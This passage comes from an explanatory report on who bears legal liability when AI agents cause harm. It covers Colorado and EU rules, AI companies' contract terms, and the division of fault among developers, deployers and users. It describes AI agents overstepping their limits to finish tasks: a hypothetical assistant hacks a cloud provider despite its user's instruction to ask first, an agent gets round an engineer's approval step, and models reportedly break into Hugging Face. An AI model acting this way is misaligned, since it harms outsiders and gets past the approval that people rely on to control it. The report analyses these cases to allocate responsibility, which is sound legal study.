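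The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. Under the EU's human oversight rules, the recruiter is supposed to catch mistakes while the system is running, whereas the Colorado reviewer steps in only after somebody has lost a job or a loan and asked for help. Colorado's approach costs less and puts human attention where a person has complained, but it doesn't help people who never ask for a review.

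Under Colorado's rule, someone can become a developer by deliberately modifying a system in a way that materially changes its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. If an unaffiliated company changes the use in this way, the earlier developer stops being the developer. Retraining that doesn't change the use doesn't shift the role. If a customer retrained a hiring tool and it began to reject good applicants at random, the original developer would still be the developer, because the tool would still be a hiring tool. In the EU, the same change could make the customer a provider under Article 25, because the tool might no longer comply.

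The statute's two roles, developer and deployer, do not fit a supply chain with more than two parties, as the state's regulator has recognised. In August 2026 the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened a consultation on draft rules to clarify the obligations of developers and deployers, with a hearing on October 26. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, the draft adds a "midstream developer", a company that builds another developer's covered technology into its own product and supplies that product to others. Such a company would have to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and then pass it on. The Attorney General also asked how to divide responsibility between a deployer and a vendor that runs the system for it.

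The statute requires courts hearing discrimination claims to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share. A developer is liable only where the deployer used the technology as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. The statute does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. It also voids contract terms that would have one company cover liability for the other's discrimination.

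The new law may not be enforced straight away. xAI sued over the 2024 statute, arguing that it was too vague and interfered with free speech. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the Attorney General agreed not to enforce either the old law or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the formal rulemaking.

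### What role-based duties miss

The postponed scan shows how harm can occur even when each party meets its own duties. The vendor's training reward and the hospital's instruction might each have been harmless alone. A duty to document the training and a duty to follow the instructions would not necessarily require anyone to test the two together. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem and adds that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power.

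The statutes may not cover the scheduler. Colorado excludes routine scheduling unless it materially influences access to something like health care, and it separately exempts most health-care providers from the duties to inform and review, except when they make decisions about employment. In the EU, high-risk status would depend largely on whether the scheduler counted as a medical device or as a system for sorting emergency patients. Although the scheduler determines which patients wait, a vendor that describes it as an ordinary calendar tool has a good chance of keeping it out of the high-risk category.

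These statutes do not compensate the patient, even when a company has plainly broken its duties. Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities. In Colorado only the Attorney General can enforce the duties to inform and review, and companies usually have 60 days to correct a violation first. To get compensation, the patient would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or the EU's new Product Liability Directive, where a breach of the AI Act might help him prove his case.

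Private individuals can fall outside these roles. If MJ Rathbun's owner had run the agent in Europe as a hobby, the owner would not have been a deployer, because the AI Act makes an exception for personal activity. The Act also mostly exempts open-source software such as OpenClaw, unless it is high-risk. The companies whose models the agent used would have duties as model providers, but those duties would not include reviewing the agent's blog posts before it published them.

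## What do contracts between companies and users settle?

The EU AI Act would not have treated MJ Rathbun's owner as a deployer, but contracts would probably have applied. Hobbyists and banks alike usually have to accept a developer's terms before using a model on its servers. An AI cannot make a contract, but the people and companies involved with it can agree on who may do what with it, who monitors it and who pays, though usually one side writes the terms and the other accepts them.

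### From developer to deployer to user

Developers have separate terms for businesses and consumers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT, with another version for people in Europe, while its business terms cover the API and ChatGPT Enterprise. Anthropic's consumer terms apply to people who use the coding agent Claude Code through a Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms apply to those who use it through the API or a company plan. Two programmers could therefore do the same work with the same agent and have different rights if it deleted their files.

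With a product like Fin, each company has a separate contract with the next, and the last contract is between the shop and its customer. Some companies buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, which adds another contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for the marketplace. Companies that connect their own software to ChatGPT agree to OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*.

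A customer may never see the developer's rules, but the companies between them have to pass those rules on. Meta's terms for its Llama API, archived by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, require a deployer to make its users comply and hold the deployer responsible if they do not. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns businesses of a similar risk under Anthropic's usage policy. If a customer got the shop's returns agent to write fake reviews of a rival, the shop could be in breach of a policy the customer had never read.

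An agent can also make contracts for its user. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), nearly every American state has adopted a statute under which "electronic agents" can form binding contracts that no human has reviewed. Someone whose agent clicks "I agree" on a hotel's website has probably accepted the hotel's terms.

### Five clauses compared

**Permitted uses.** Developers ban some uses outright and allow others on conditions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version of its policy, which took effect on November 12 and applies to both businesses and consumers. The new version puts the rules on fake accounts and other deceptive campaigns in one section, clarifies the conditions for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

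Many of these conditions concern human oversight. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that high-risk uses in health, law and finance require a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. When Claude controls hardware, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it. OpenAI leaves more to the customer. A 2025 version of its business agreement requires the customer to evaluate whether output is accurate and appropriate for its purpose. A 2024 version of that clause included the words "including by utilizing human review as appropriate", but the 2025 version does not mention human review.

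**Responsibility for what the AI does.** The same OpenAI clause makes the business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Meta's new commercial terms, which cover businesses on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, use the phrase more broadly. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, the customer is "solely responsible" for the AI features and whatever they produce, and bears all the risks. OpenAI's wording fits a business that reads an answer and then decides what to do with it. Meta's wording is much clearer about cases where an agent acts without anyone making that decision, such as when it sends a refund to the wrong person.

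Meta planned to introduce these terms on October 30, 2026. The Rio Times' *What Meta's New Terms Actually Say* reports that Meta moved the date to November 20 and said it might delay them further. By early November, courts in Oslo and São Paulo had suspended all or part of the terms for the organisations that had sued. Those disputes were about Meta's plan to collect material from businesses' websites, so they did not test the AI clause.

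Consumers accept responsibility too. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 make the user responsible for "all Actions", and the user promises that directing Claude to take them will not break the law. xAI's business agreement makes the customer responsible for actions "taken by Customer or its Permitted Users" in its accounts. That clause is written with people in mind, and it leaves room to argue about whether the customer is responsible for something an agent did that no permitted user had requested.

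**Caps on liability.** A cap is the most one side will have to pay the other, whatever the loss. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its total liability to merchants at $1,000. They also exclude both sides' liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, with exceptions that include gross negligence. Meta's terms for business AI exclude its liability for customers' lost profits and revenue as far as the law permits. Anthropic's contracts also contain caps, but it warned investors in its prospectus that they may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

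An **indemnity** is a promise to pay for the other side's losses, usually including its legal costs. The indemnities that developers give business customers mostly cover intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service Terms* protect Enterprise customers against certain claims over their use of output. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes the protection that Anthropic introduced for paying business customers in January 2024. That protection covered claims that authorised use of Claude or its output infringed someone's copyright, patent or trademark. It excluded claims arising from the customer's changes to the output or from combining Claude with other companies' technology. The exclusion for combinations could matter a lot for agents, which normally combine a model with other companies' tools.

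None of this would help a shop whose agent had revealed an address. Meta's terms instead require the business to indemnify Meta for claims arising from the business's use of Meta's Business Agents. If an agent on WhatsApp misstated a shop's refund policy, the shop might have to compensate the customer and also pay Meta's lawyers.

### The terms of 86 AI products

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, checked how common such clauses are. They combined a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients, and kept 86 after exclusions. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants reviewed each set.

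| Term | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User must indemnify the provider | 75 | 87% |
| Provider indemnifies the user for some copyright claims | 2 | 2% |
| Terms exclude negligence claims against the provider | 73 | 85% |
| Terms fix or cap damages | 72 | 84% |
| Provider, but not the user, may change the terms | 76 | 88% |
| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 | 55% |

The two exceptions in the second row are Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot. Most caps combine a fixed sum with what the user has paid. Under Firefly's terms, for example, Adobe will pay no more than $100 or the last three months' fees, whichever is greater. Caps that are only a fixed sum range from $50 to $500.

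Some results were better for users. Arbitration clauses and bans on class actions were less common than in a broader survey of online terms, and the clauses on who pays for arbitration were mostly neutral or favourable to users. At least one provider had not checked its own terms carefully. Janitor AI's terms send disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", California, which does not exist, and Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI wrote the terms.

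The survey counts products rather than users, so it gives a small video tool the same weight as ChatGPT. It leaves out companies that rely mainly on private agreements, so it doesn't show what a bank can get by negotiating. It also counts negligence clauses broadly, including the statement in Claude's terms that people use the service "solely at your own risk", which a court might read more narrowly than an explicit waiver. Even so, the split on indemnities is very lopsided, at 75 products to two.

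### What contracts do well

The lawyers, academics and company representatives in IMDA's working group agreed that contracts are an effective and efficient way to set out what each party expects of an agent and who is responsible at each stage. A contract sets these duties in advance, whereas a court in a negligence case has to decide afterwards what reasonable care would have been. The hospital and its scheduling vendor can agree that the vendor will test every retrained version on old bookings, that a nurse will approve any change to an urgent scan, and that the vendor will keep the logs for a year. If any of these things isn't done, it is fairly clear who broke the agreement.

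The way a contract divides risk also affects the price. Suppose a vendor sells its agent to 1,000 hospitals and expects one of them each year to suffer a £2 million loss. If the vendor accepts the whole loss, it has to add £2,000 to each hospital's annual price. If it caps its liability at £100,000, it has to add only £100, and the hospital that suffers the loss bears the other £1.9 million. A hospital with good insurance might sensibly choose the lower price. But both sides need some idea of how often the agent will go wrong, and Anthropic has told investors that claims over agents could be significant and unpredictable.

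### People outside the contract and people with no say in it

The man whose address Fin disclosed normally cannot enforce the contract between Intercom and the shop, but in English law the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 makes an exception. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit him, unless the parties did not intend him to have that right. Commercial contracts usually include a sentence excluding this right.

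Privity also protects him, because a cap he never agreed to doesn't limit his claim. Suppose he proves that the shop was negligent and wins £30,000, but the underlying fault was in Intercom's retraining. If the shop's contract limits its total claims against Intercom to £10,000, the shop must bear the other £20,000. If he sues Intercom instead, he can recover the full amount, but an indemnity in the same contract might let Intercom reclaim it from the shop. So the contract can't stop him from being paid if he can prove his case against a defendant able to pay, but it may determine which company bears the loss.

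The contract may also affect whether a court finds that he was owed a duty of care. According to IMDA, Singapore courts can consider the contracts between the parties and their relative bargaining power when deciding this. So a company that accepts a task in a contract may find it harder to argue later that it was not responsible for the task.

The shop is a party to the contract but may have had little influence on its terms. Meta does not negotiate its commercial terms, and a business that objects has to stop using Meta's products for business purposes. A shop that gets most of its orders through Instagram therefore has little choice. Consumers have even less. Research cited by Newman and Sawicki found that only 0.2% of internet users in a large sample clicked through to the terms. Reading them would not have helped much either, because the provider can usually change them later and, in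 more than half of the products surveyed, need not give meaningful notice.

IMDA's working group worried that the weaker parties would bear most of the risk if the market were left to itself. This happens with other products too, but an agent can do more damage than a chatbot, and it's harder to prove who was at fault. The group suggested further study of simpler dispute procedures, presumptions in the victim's favour and special rules for particular sectors.

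### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. This partly shields the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions that automation had left them little practice in handling. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

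A supervision clause can create a crumple zone by making a person answerable for errors she has little chance of catching. Suppose the vendor's contract requires the hospital to review every change the scheduling agent makes. The hospital gives the job to one clerk, and the agent makes 600 changes a day, which leaves her 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Her screen shows the old and new times but not the patient's condition or the agent's reason. She approves the change that postpones the urgent scan, as she has approved thousands of harmless ones, and is recorded as the approver.

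The vendor could then argue that the hospital failed to supervise, and the hospital could argue that the clerk did. Anthropic's requirement that the reviewer have authority to change a recommendation is better than a duty only to review, but a reviewer who lacks time or information can do little with that authority. A fairer contract would require the vendor to flag and explain changes to urgent scans, and the hospital to limit how many changes one person has to check.

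Newman and Sawicki apply Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to copyright. A user may ask for a picture of a superhero and unknowingly get one that closely resembles a protected work. She can't inspect the training data or predict the output. Yet of the 72 products whose terms contain promises by the user, half require her to promise that her use won't infringe anyone's rights. If it does, she may have to reimburse the provider for a result that depended far more on the provider's design than on what she did.

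A consumer who is responsible for "all Actions" has a similar problem when an agent works overnight or, as Anthropic says some of its agents can, for days at a time. She could reduce the risk by granting fewer permissions, but she cannot watch every step, and an agent would be pointless if she had to. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. But according to Free Press Journal, he has also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

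### When the law overrides a disclaimer

Laws such as the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 limit what companies can disclaim. Suppose the furniture shop's terms read: "Our assistant may make mistakes, and we accept no liability for them." If the lamp arrived broken and Fin wrongly refused a refund, the customer would keep her statutory rights over faulty goods, because the Act doesn't let a trader exclude them. If the shop's negligence injured her, perhaps because Fin gave her dangerous wiring instructions, the Act would also prevent the shop from using its terms to exclude or restrict its liability.

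For other losses, the Act applies a fairness test. A term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to her detriment. A prominent warning that Fin can make mistakes might pass. A clause making her reimburse the shop for every loss connected with Fin would be much less likely to pass. The fairness rules apply even if the terms choose Californian law, as long as the contract has a close connection with the UK.

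Businesses get less protection than consumers. In Britain, a court can refuse to enforce some exclusions in standard business terms if they are unreasonable, which depends partly on each side's bargaining strength. Many international contracts fall outside that rule. Australia gives small businesses some protection, and the terms for one of Meta's workplace services add provisions for those covered by Australian consumer law.

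American courts are more willing to enforce such terms. According to Newman and Sawicki, they generally uphold waivers of negligence claims and caps on damages, but are less settled on clauses that exclude whole categories of damages from consumer contracts. But in *Johnson v. Continental Finance* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because one side could change the terms whenever it liked, which made that side's promise illusory under state law.

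Striking out a clause may not undo its effects, because customers who believe it will often give up without asking a lawyer. Newman and Sawicki therefore recommend penalties for companies that use too many one-sided terms, in addition to making some terms void. Penalties seem right for clauses that a company knows are unenforceable, but they would be harsher on a company that guessed wrong about an unsettled rule.

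A contract cannot transfer criminal guilt. Dickinson Wright describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two American senators announced in October 2026. It could expose those who build and run AI agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. If it passed, a contract might still require a customer to reimburse a developer for some civil damages, but the customer could not be convicted in the developer's place.

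### Should developers pass responsibility down the chain?

Developers have a reasonable case for making customers responsible. A model's developer does not know whether a customer will use it to recommend lamps or to schedule scans, and does not control the permissions the customer grants. The customer can set a refund limit or decide that the task is too risky. If the developer paid for every loss, customers would have less reason to take these precautions, and IMDA's working group recognised this moral hazard as a drawback of strict liability. A company that charges $20 a month for an agent also can't easily promise to cover a $31,000 sponsorship every time the agent goes wrong. Even Newman and Sawicki accept that it may be unfair to blame a provider whose safeguards a user deliberately evaded.

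But the customer often can't see or change what went wrong. National Law Review observes that Meta builds and controls the model behind its Business Agents, while the business that has the least insight into the model bears the consequences. That business can't repair a fault in the weights by writing careful instructions. Meta could repair it for everyone, but has less financial reason to do so if its customers pay for the damage. A developer may also be able to absorb a loss that would bankrupt a user.

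The developers' argument is strongest for losses caused by the customer's choice of task, instructions and permissions. It does not justify making the customer solely responsible for a fault that the developer knew about or could have found by testing. A contract could easily treat these two kinds of loss separately and set the cap on the developer's liability for its share high enough to matter. A bank that commissions its own agent might get such a clause by asking, but the furniture shop will probably have to wait until a law requires one or a supplier offers one to win customers.

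## Who pays when several parties shared control?

A contract can settle how a developer and a deployer share a loss between themselves, but a court must decide which parties owe an outsider anything and how much each one pays. The IMDA paper applies these questions to a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant commits a crime that nobody wanted.

### Alice's assistant breaks into a cloud provider

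Company Y sells a personal assistant that can operate a computer by clicking and typing. Y built it on another company's model and uses a third company's tool to control the browser. In its terms, Y forbids illegal uses, warns that the assistant may take unexpected actions, and says the user remains responsible for them.

Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by Z, a cloud provider, and gives the assistant a secure link to it. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

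At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the document, although Z has taken its industry's standard security measures. The hack prolongs the outage, which costs Z money. It also exposes the documents of other customers to the public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the assistant labels the hack a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but adds that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

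Something similar may already have happened in Australia. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

### Duty and breach

Z's other customers have no contract with Alice, Y or the developer, so they would probably sue in negligence. Z would probably also sue Y and the developer in negligence. Each claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Under Singapore law, this requires proximity as well as foreseeable harm. Proximity means a sufficiently close and direct relationship between claimant and defendant.

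The working group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Proximity was harder to establish, because Y had never dealt with the people whose documents leaked, and a duty to everyone its assistant might affect would come close to a duty to the whole world. The maker of the ginger beer in *Donoghue v Stevenson* also owed a duty to a stranger, but only because she drank what he made, whereas Alice's assistant could harm anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. The argument for proximity was that companies like Y want huge numbers of people to use their products, and that people already expect them to fix security flaws. Some members also thought that a party with more control over an agent is closer to the agent's victims and should have had them in mind.

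If there was a duty, the court would compare what each party did with what it could reasonably have done with the parts it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal shortcuts. It could also have told Y about known weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Y could have tested the finished assistant for the same faults, added its own safeguards and let users approve risky steps. The browser tool worked correctly, so its supplier would probably be at fault only if the tool should have blocked what the assistant did, for instance visiting a website already known to be harmful.

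Y markets the assistant to the general public, so the group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She does well by that standard, because she set a payment limit and told the assistant to ask her first. She could have stayed up until midnight to supervise it, but few people would buy an assistant that required this.

Y looks the most exposed to liability of the three if the only approval rule was the one Alice typed. It could have built an approval step into the software, where the model's reasoning about whether she was awake would have made no difference. But it isn't settled what level of safeguards counts as reasonable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that claimants would have a harder time while the norms for AI safety are still emerging. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing,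 as it has in computer security.

If Z's security was poor, a court could also reduce the damages Z receives, and Z might have to compensate its customers. The group asked whether businesses should now guard against AI agents specifically, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out.

### Causation and foreseeability

The claimants must also prove that a party's carelessness caused the loss. The model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions together led to the break-in. The written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that the assistant recognised her instruction but disregarded it, so a better-worded prompt would probably have changed nothing. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached a decision, so a court could not simply treat it as proof of why the assistant acted as it did.

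The working group disagreed about how serious the problems of proof are. Some members thought courts could manage, since they already deal with complicated evidence. Others thought AI made proof much harder than earlier technology did. An expert can read ordinary code and find the mistake, but with a trained model the expert would also have to examine the training data, and nobody can say how many examples would have been enough to train it properly.

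Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning would work for the break-in at Z, which was plainly wrong whatever happened inside the model, but it would not show whether the developer or Y was at fault. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

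The last requirement is that the type of loss was foreseeable, even if the exact way it came about was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of the lamps, so the defendant was liable. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it must have known that a trading agent could cause financial loss.

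Whether a loss was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the type of harm. Almost any loss is foreseeable if the court calls it "financial loss", but few are if the description is as narrow as "identity theft following a break-in at a cloud provider". The group thought the hack was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books restaurants. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so all the parties should have foreseen even unusual actions. That argument goes too far, because it would make every loss foreseeable.

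A better reason for the developer to worry is that this behaviour is no longer surprising. The group discussed a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation, "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which applies equally well to what Alice's assistant did. A developer would now find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to hack something to finish a job, though Alice could still argue this fairly convincingly.

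### When everyone took care

Suppose the developer tested the model properly, Y built in an approval step, Alice wrote her instructions carefully and Z protected its servers. Suppose also that the assistant gets around all of these safeguards and the break-in still happens. The working group considered this a real possibility because current safeguards have limits, especially for general-purpose agents. Under negligence law, nobody would be liable, and Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

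That is the normal result when an accident is nobody's fault. It looks less fair here because the companies earn money from the assistant, while Z's customers got nothing from it and could have done little except store their documents elsewhere. The companies could also spread the cost over all their users.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the possible responses into three kinds. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The net is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Only the net is sure to help Z's customers when everyone took care. The carrot could leave them worse off, because a company that passed its audit might be immune even if it had been careless in a way the auditors missed. But a no-fault scheme gives companies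 little reason to prevent accidents unless those with more accidents pay more into it.

### Strict liability, with one party paying first

Strict liability would also cover the case in which nobody is to blame. Some members of the group saw a precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Others did not want to put AI agents in the same category as dangerous things.

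The group considered two ways to organise strict liability among several companies. In the first, the law would let a victim claim from any of several parties, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer. The companies would then argue about their shares in separate proceedings, which would take into account how much control each one had. Those proceedings could take years, so the second option is to have the law name one company to pay first and then recover what it can from the rest. Britain's law on self-driving cars gives that role to the insurer.

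The group suggested choosing the first payer by how much money it has or how close it is to the harm. In Alice's case, the two criteria may lead to different companies. Y is closer and easier to find, because its name is on the assistant. But if Y is a start-up with six employees, a right to be paid first by Y would be worth very little. The developer is more likely to have the money. Whoever pays first also risks not getting the money back from the other companies, for example because one is bankrupt or a contract caps what it owes.

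There are several objections to strict liability:

- **Unlimited losses:** One break-in could expose a million people's documents, and companies may stay out of a market where they can't estimate the worst case.
- **Careless users:** Users may take fewer precautions if they know that a company will pay.
- **No credit for care:** A company that tests thoroughly is liable on the same terms as one that does not.

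The last objection is weaker than it looks, because a careful company should have fewer accidents across many customers and therefore pay less. Some members added that even a careful company chose to release something it knew to be unpredictable. Making careless users bear part of the loss would answer much of the second objection.

The first objection is more serious. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or capping the amount. It also mentioned limiting liability by distance from the agent, to "one hop" or "two hops". A one-hop limit might keep liability manageable by excluding the people least able to protect themselves. Z could presumably claim because the assistant attacked its servers, but the customers who lost money to identity thieves might not be able to.

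Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. A legislature would therefore probably have to impose it.

### How courts divide a loss

When several parties are liable, courts in most common-law systems assign each a percentage of the fault. If the claimant was also at fault, the damages fall by the claimant's percentage. If Z lost $40,000 and was 25% to blame because of weak security, it could recover at most $30,000. In many American states, a claimant who was mostly to blame gets nothing.

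Courts have no formula for setting each party's percentage. In England, a 1978 statute requires the court to set a contribution that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. Judges look at how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. The American Law Institute's guidance on apportionment lists similar factors, including a party's awareness of the risk and the strength of the causal connection.

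A party's share of the fault doesn't always limit how much the victim can collect from it. Suppose one of Z's customers lost $100,000, and the court finds Y 50% at fault, the developer 30% and Alice 20%. Under joint and several liability, the customer can demand the whole $100,000 from the developer. The developer can then seek the other parties' shares from them, $50,000 from Y and $20,000 from Alice. This is called a claim for contribution.

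If Y is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay Y's share as well. Some courts would instead divide that share between the developer and Alice in proportion to their fault, so the developer would end up paying $60,000 and Alice $40,000. Either way, the customer is paid in full as long as the developer can pay.

Under several liability, each party owes the victim only its own share. The customer could collect $30,000 from the developer and $20,000 from Alice, but would lose the $50,000 that Y could not pay. In most California cases, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

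Joint and several liability can be hard on a rich defendant with a small share of the responsibility, because it may have to pay the shares of defendants who can't. In an AI supply chain, the rich defendant will often be the developer, and a claimant with any case against the developer will have good reason to sue it. Several liability moves the risk that a defendant can't pay to the victim, who usually had less to do with the harm than anyone else.

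### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a jury in Miami divided a loss between the driver of a partly automated car and its manufacturer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo in April 2019. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee had gone through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone.

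According to figures from the Expert Institute, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and were not reduced to match Tesla's share of the fault. Tesla's total was about $243 million.

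Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases, so Tesla owed compensation only for its own share. The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. He was not part of the trial because he had already settled the claim over Benavides's death, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. A jury can therefore assign most of the blame to someone who is not on trial. Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have had to pay the full $129 million, less some credit for what McGee had paid.

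In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief supporting Tesla, which argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. On November 9, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the award.

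On appeal, Tesla blames the crash on the driver's recklessness rather than any defect in the car. The victims reply that he had been misled about how safe Autopilot was, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). If the victims are right, Tesla encouraged some of the carelessness counted in the driver's 67% share of fault, and a single percentage for each party can't show this. The same problem would arise if Y had advertised its assistant as safe to leave alone overnight and then blamed Alice for doing so.

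The case is also simpler than most AI cases because Tesla both built the car and designed Autopilot. The jury did not have to divide the maker's 33% share among a developer, a trainer and a deployer.

### How shares affect precautions

The shares also influence what companies do before anything goes wrong. In the following invented example, a developer and a deployer can each take a precaution against harm an agent may do to outsiders. The expected loss is the average loss per year, given how likely the harm is.

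| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Deployer only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The total is lowest, at 50, when both take care. If the developer is strictly liable for the whole loss, it takes care, because spending 20 reduces its expected liability by 40. The deployer pays for none of the harm, so it does nothing, and the total is 80. If the deployer is liable for the whole loss instead, it spends 10 to save 50, the developer does nothing, and the total is 60.

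Splitting the loss equally also gives 60. Once the deployer is taking care, the developer's precaution would reduce the loss from 50 to 20. The developer bears half the loss, so it would spend 20 on the precaution to save 15.

Let *s* be the developer's share of the loss. If the deployer takes care, the developer saves 30*s* by taking care too. Its precaution costs 20, so it will take care only if its share is at least two thirds. If the developer takes care, the deployer's precaution reduces the loss from 60 to 20 and saves the deployer 40(1 − *s*). That precaution costs 10, so the deployer's share must be at least a quarter and the developer's at most three quarters. Both companies therefore take care only if the developer bears between two thirds and three quarters of the loss. At 70%, for example, the developer expects to pay 34 in total and the deployer 16, including the cost of their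 precautions.

Because the deployer's precaution is the cheapest in the example, a court that missed this range would do more damage by assigning the developer too large a share than too small a one. If the companies expected the developer to bear 64%, the total would be 60. If they expected it to bear 76%, the deployer would stop taking care and the total would rise to 80.

A deployer with no money has nothing to lose in court, so it will not take care. If the developer's share is 70%, the total is 80 under either joint and several liability or several liability. Of the remaining loss of 60, the developer pays all under joint and several liability, while under several liability the victims bear the deployer's 30% share, which is 18.

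The companies could also bargain. If the developer is liable for everything, it could pay the deployer 25 to take the precaution that costs the deployer 10 and saves the developer 40, and both would gain. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, parties will reach the efficient result whoever is liable at the start. Here, cheap bargaining could bring the total to 50 under any split of liability. But a developer with 100,000 deployers can't negotiate with each one, and can't easily check whether a deployer is really reading its agent's logs.

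Negligence law could produce 50 without a court having to set each company's share precisely. If a court held each company liable whenever it failed to take its precaution, both would take it, because each precaution costs less than the extra loss from omitting it. When both take care, the victims would bear the remaining loss of 20, whereas under strict liability the companies would bear it.

Both approaches require information that courts rarely have. A court applying negligence law in this way must know which precautions were worth taking, and a court setting the right share must know how much each precaution would have reduced the loss, with and without the other one. Nobody has figures like these for Alice's assistant. Still, the example shows that equal shares, or full liability for the richest company, may not lead everyone to be careful.

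### The EU Product Liability Directive

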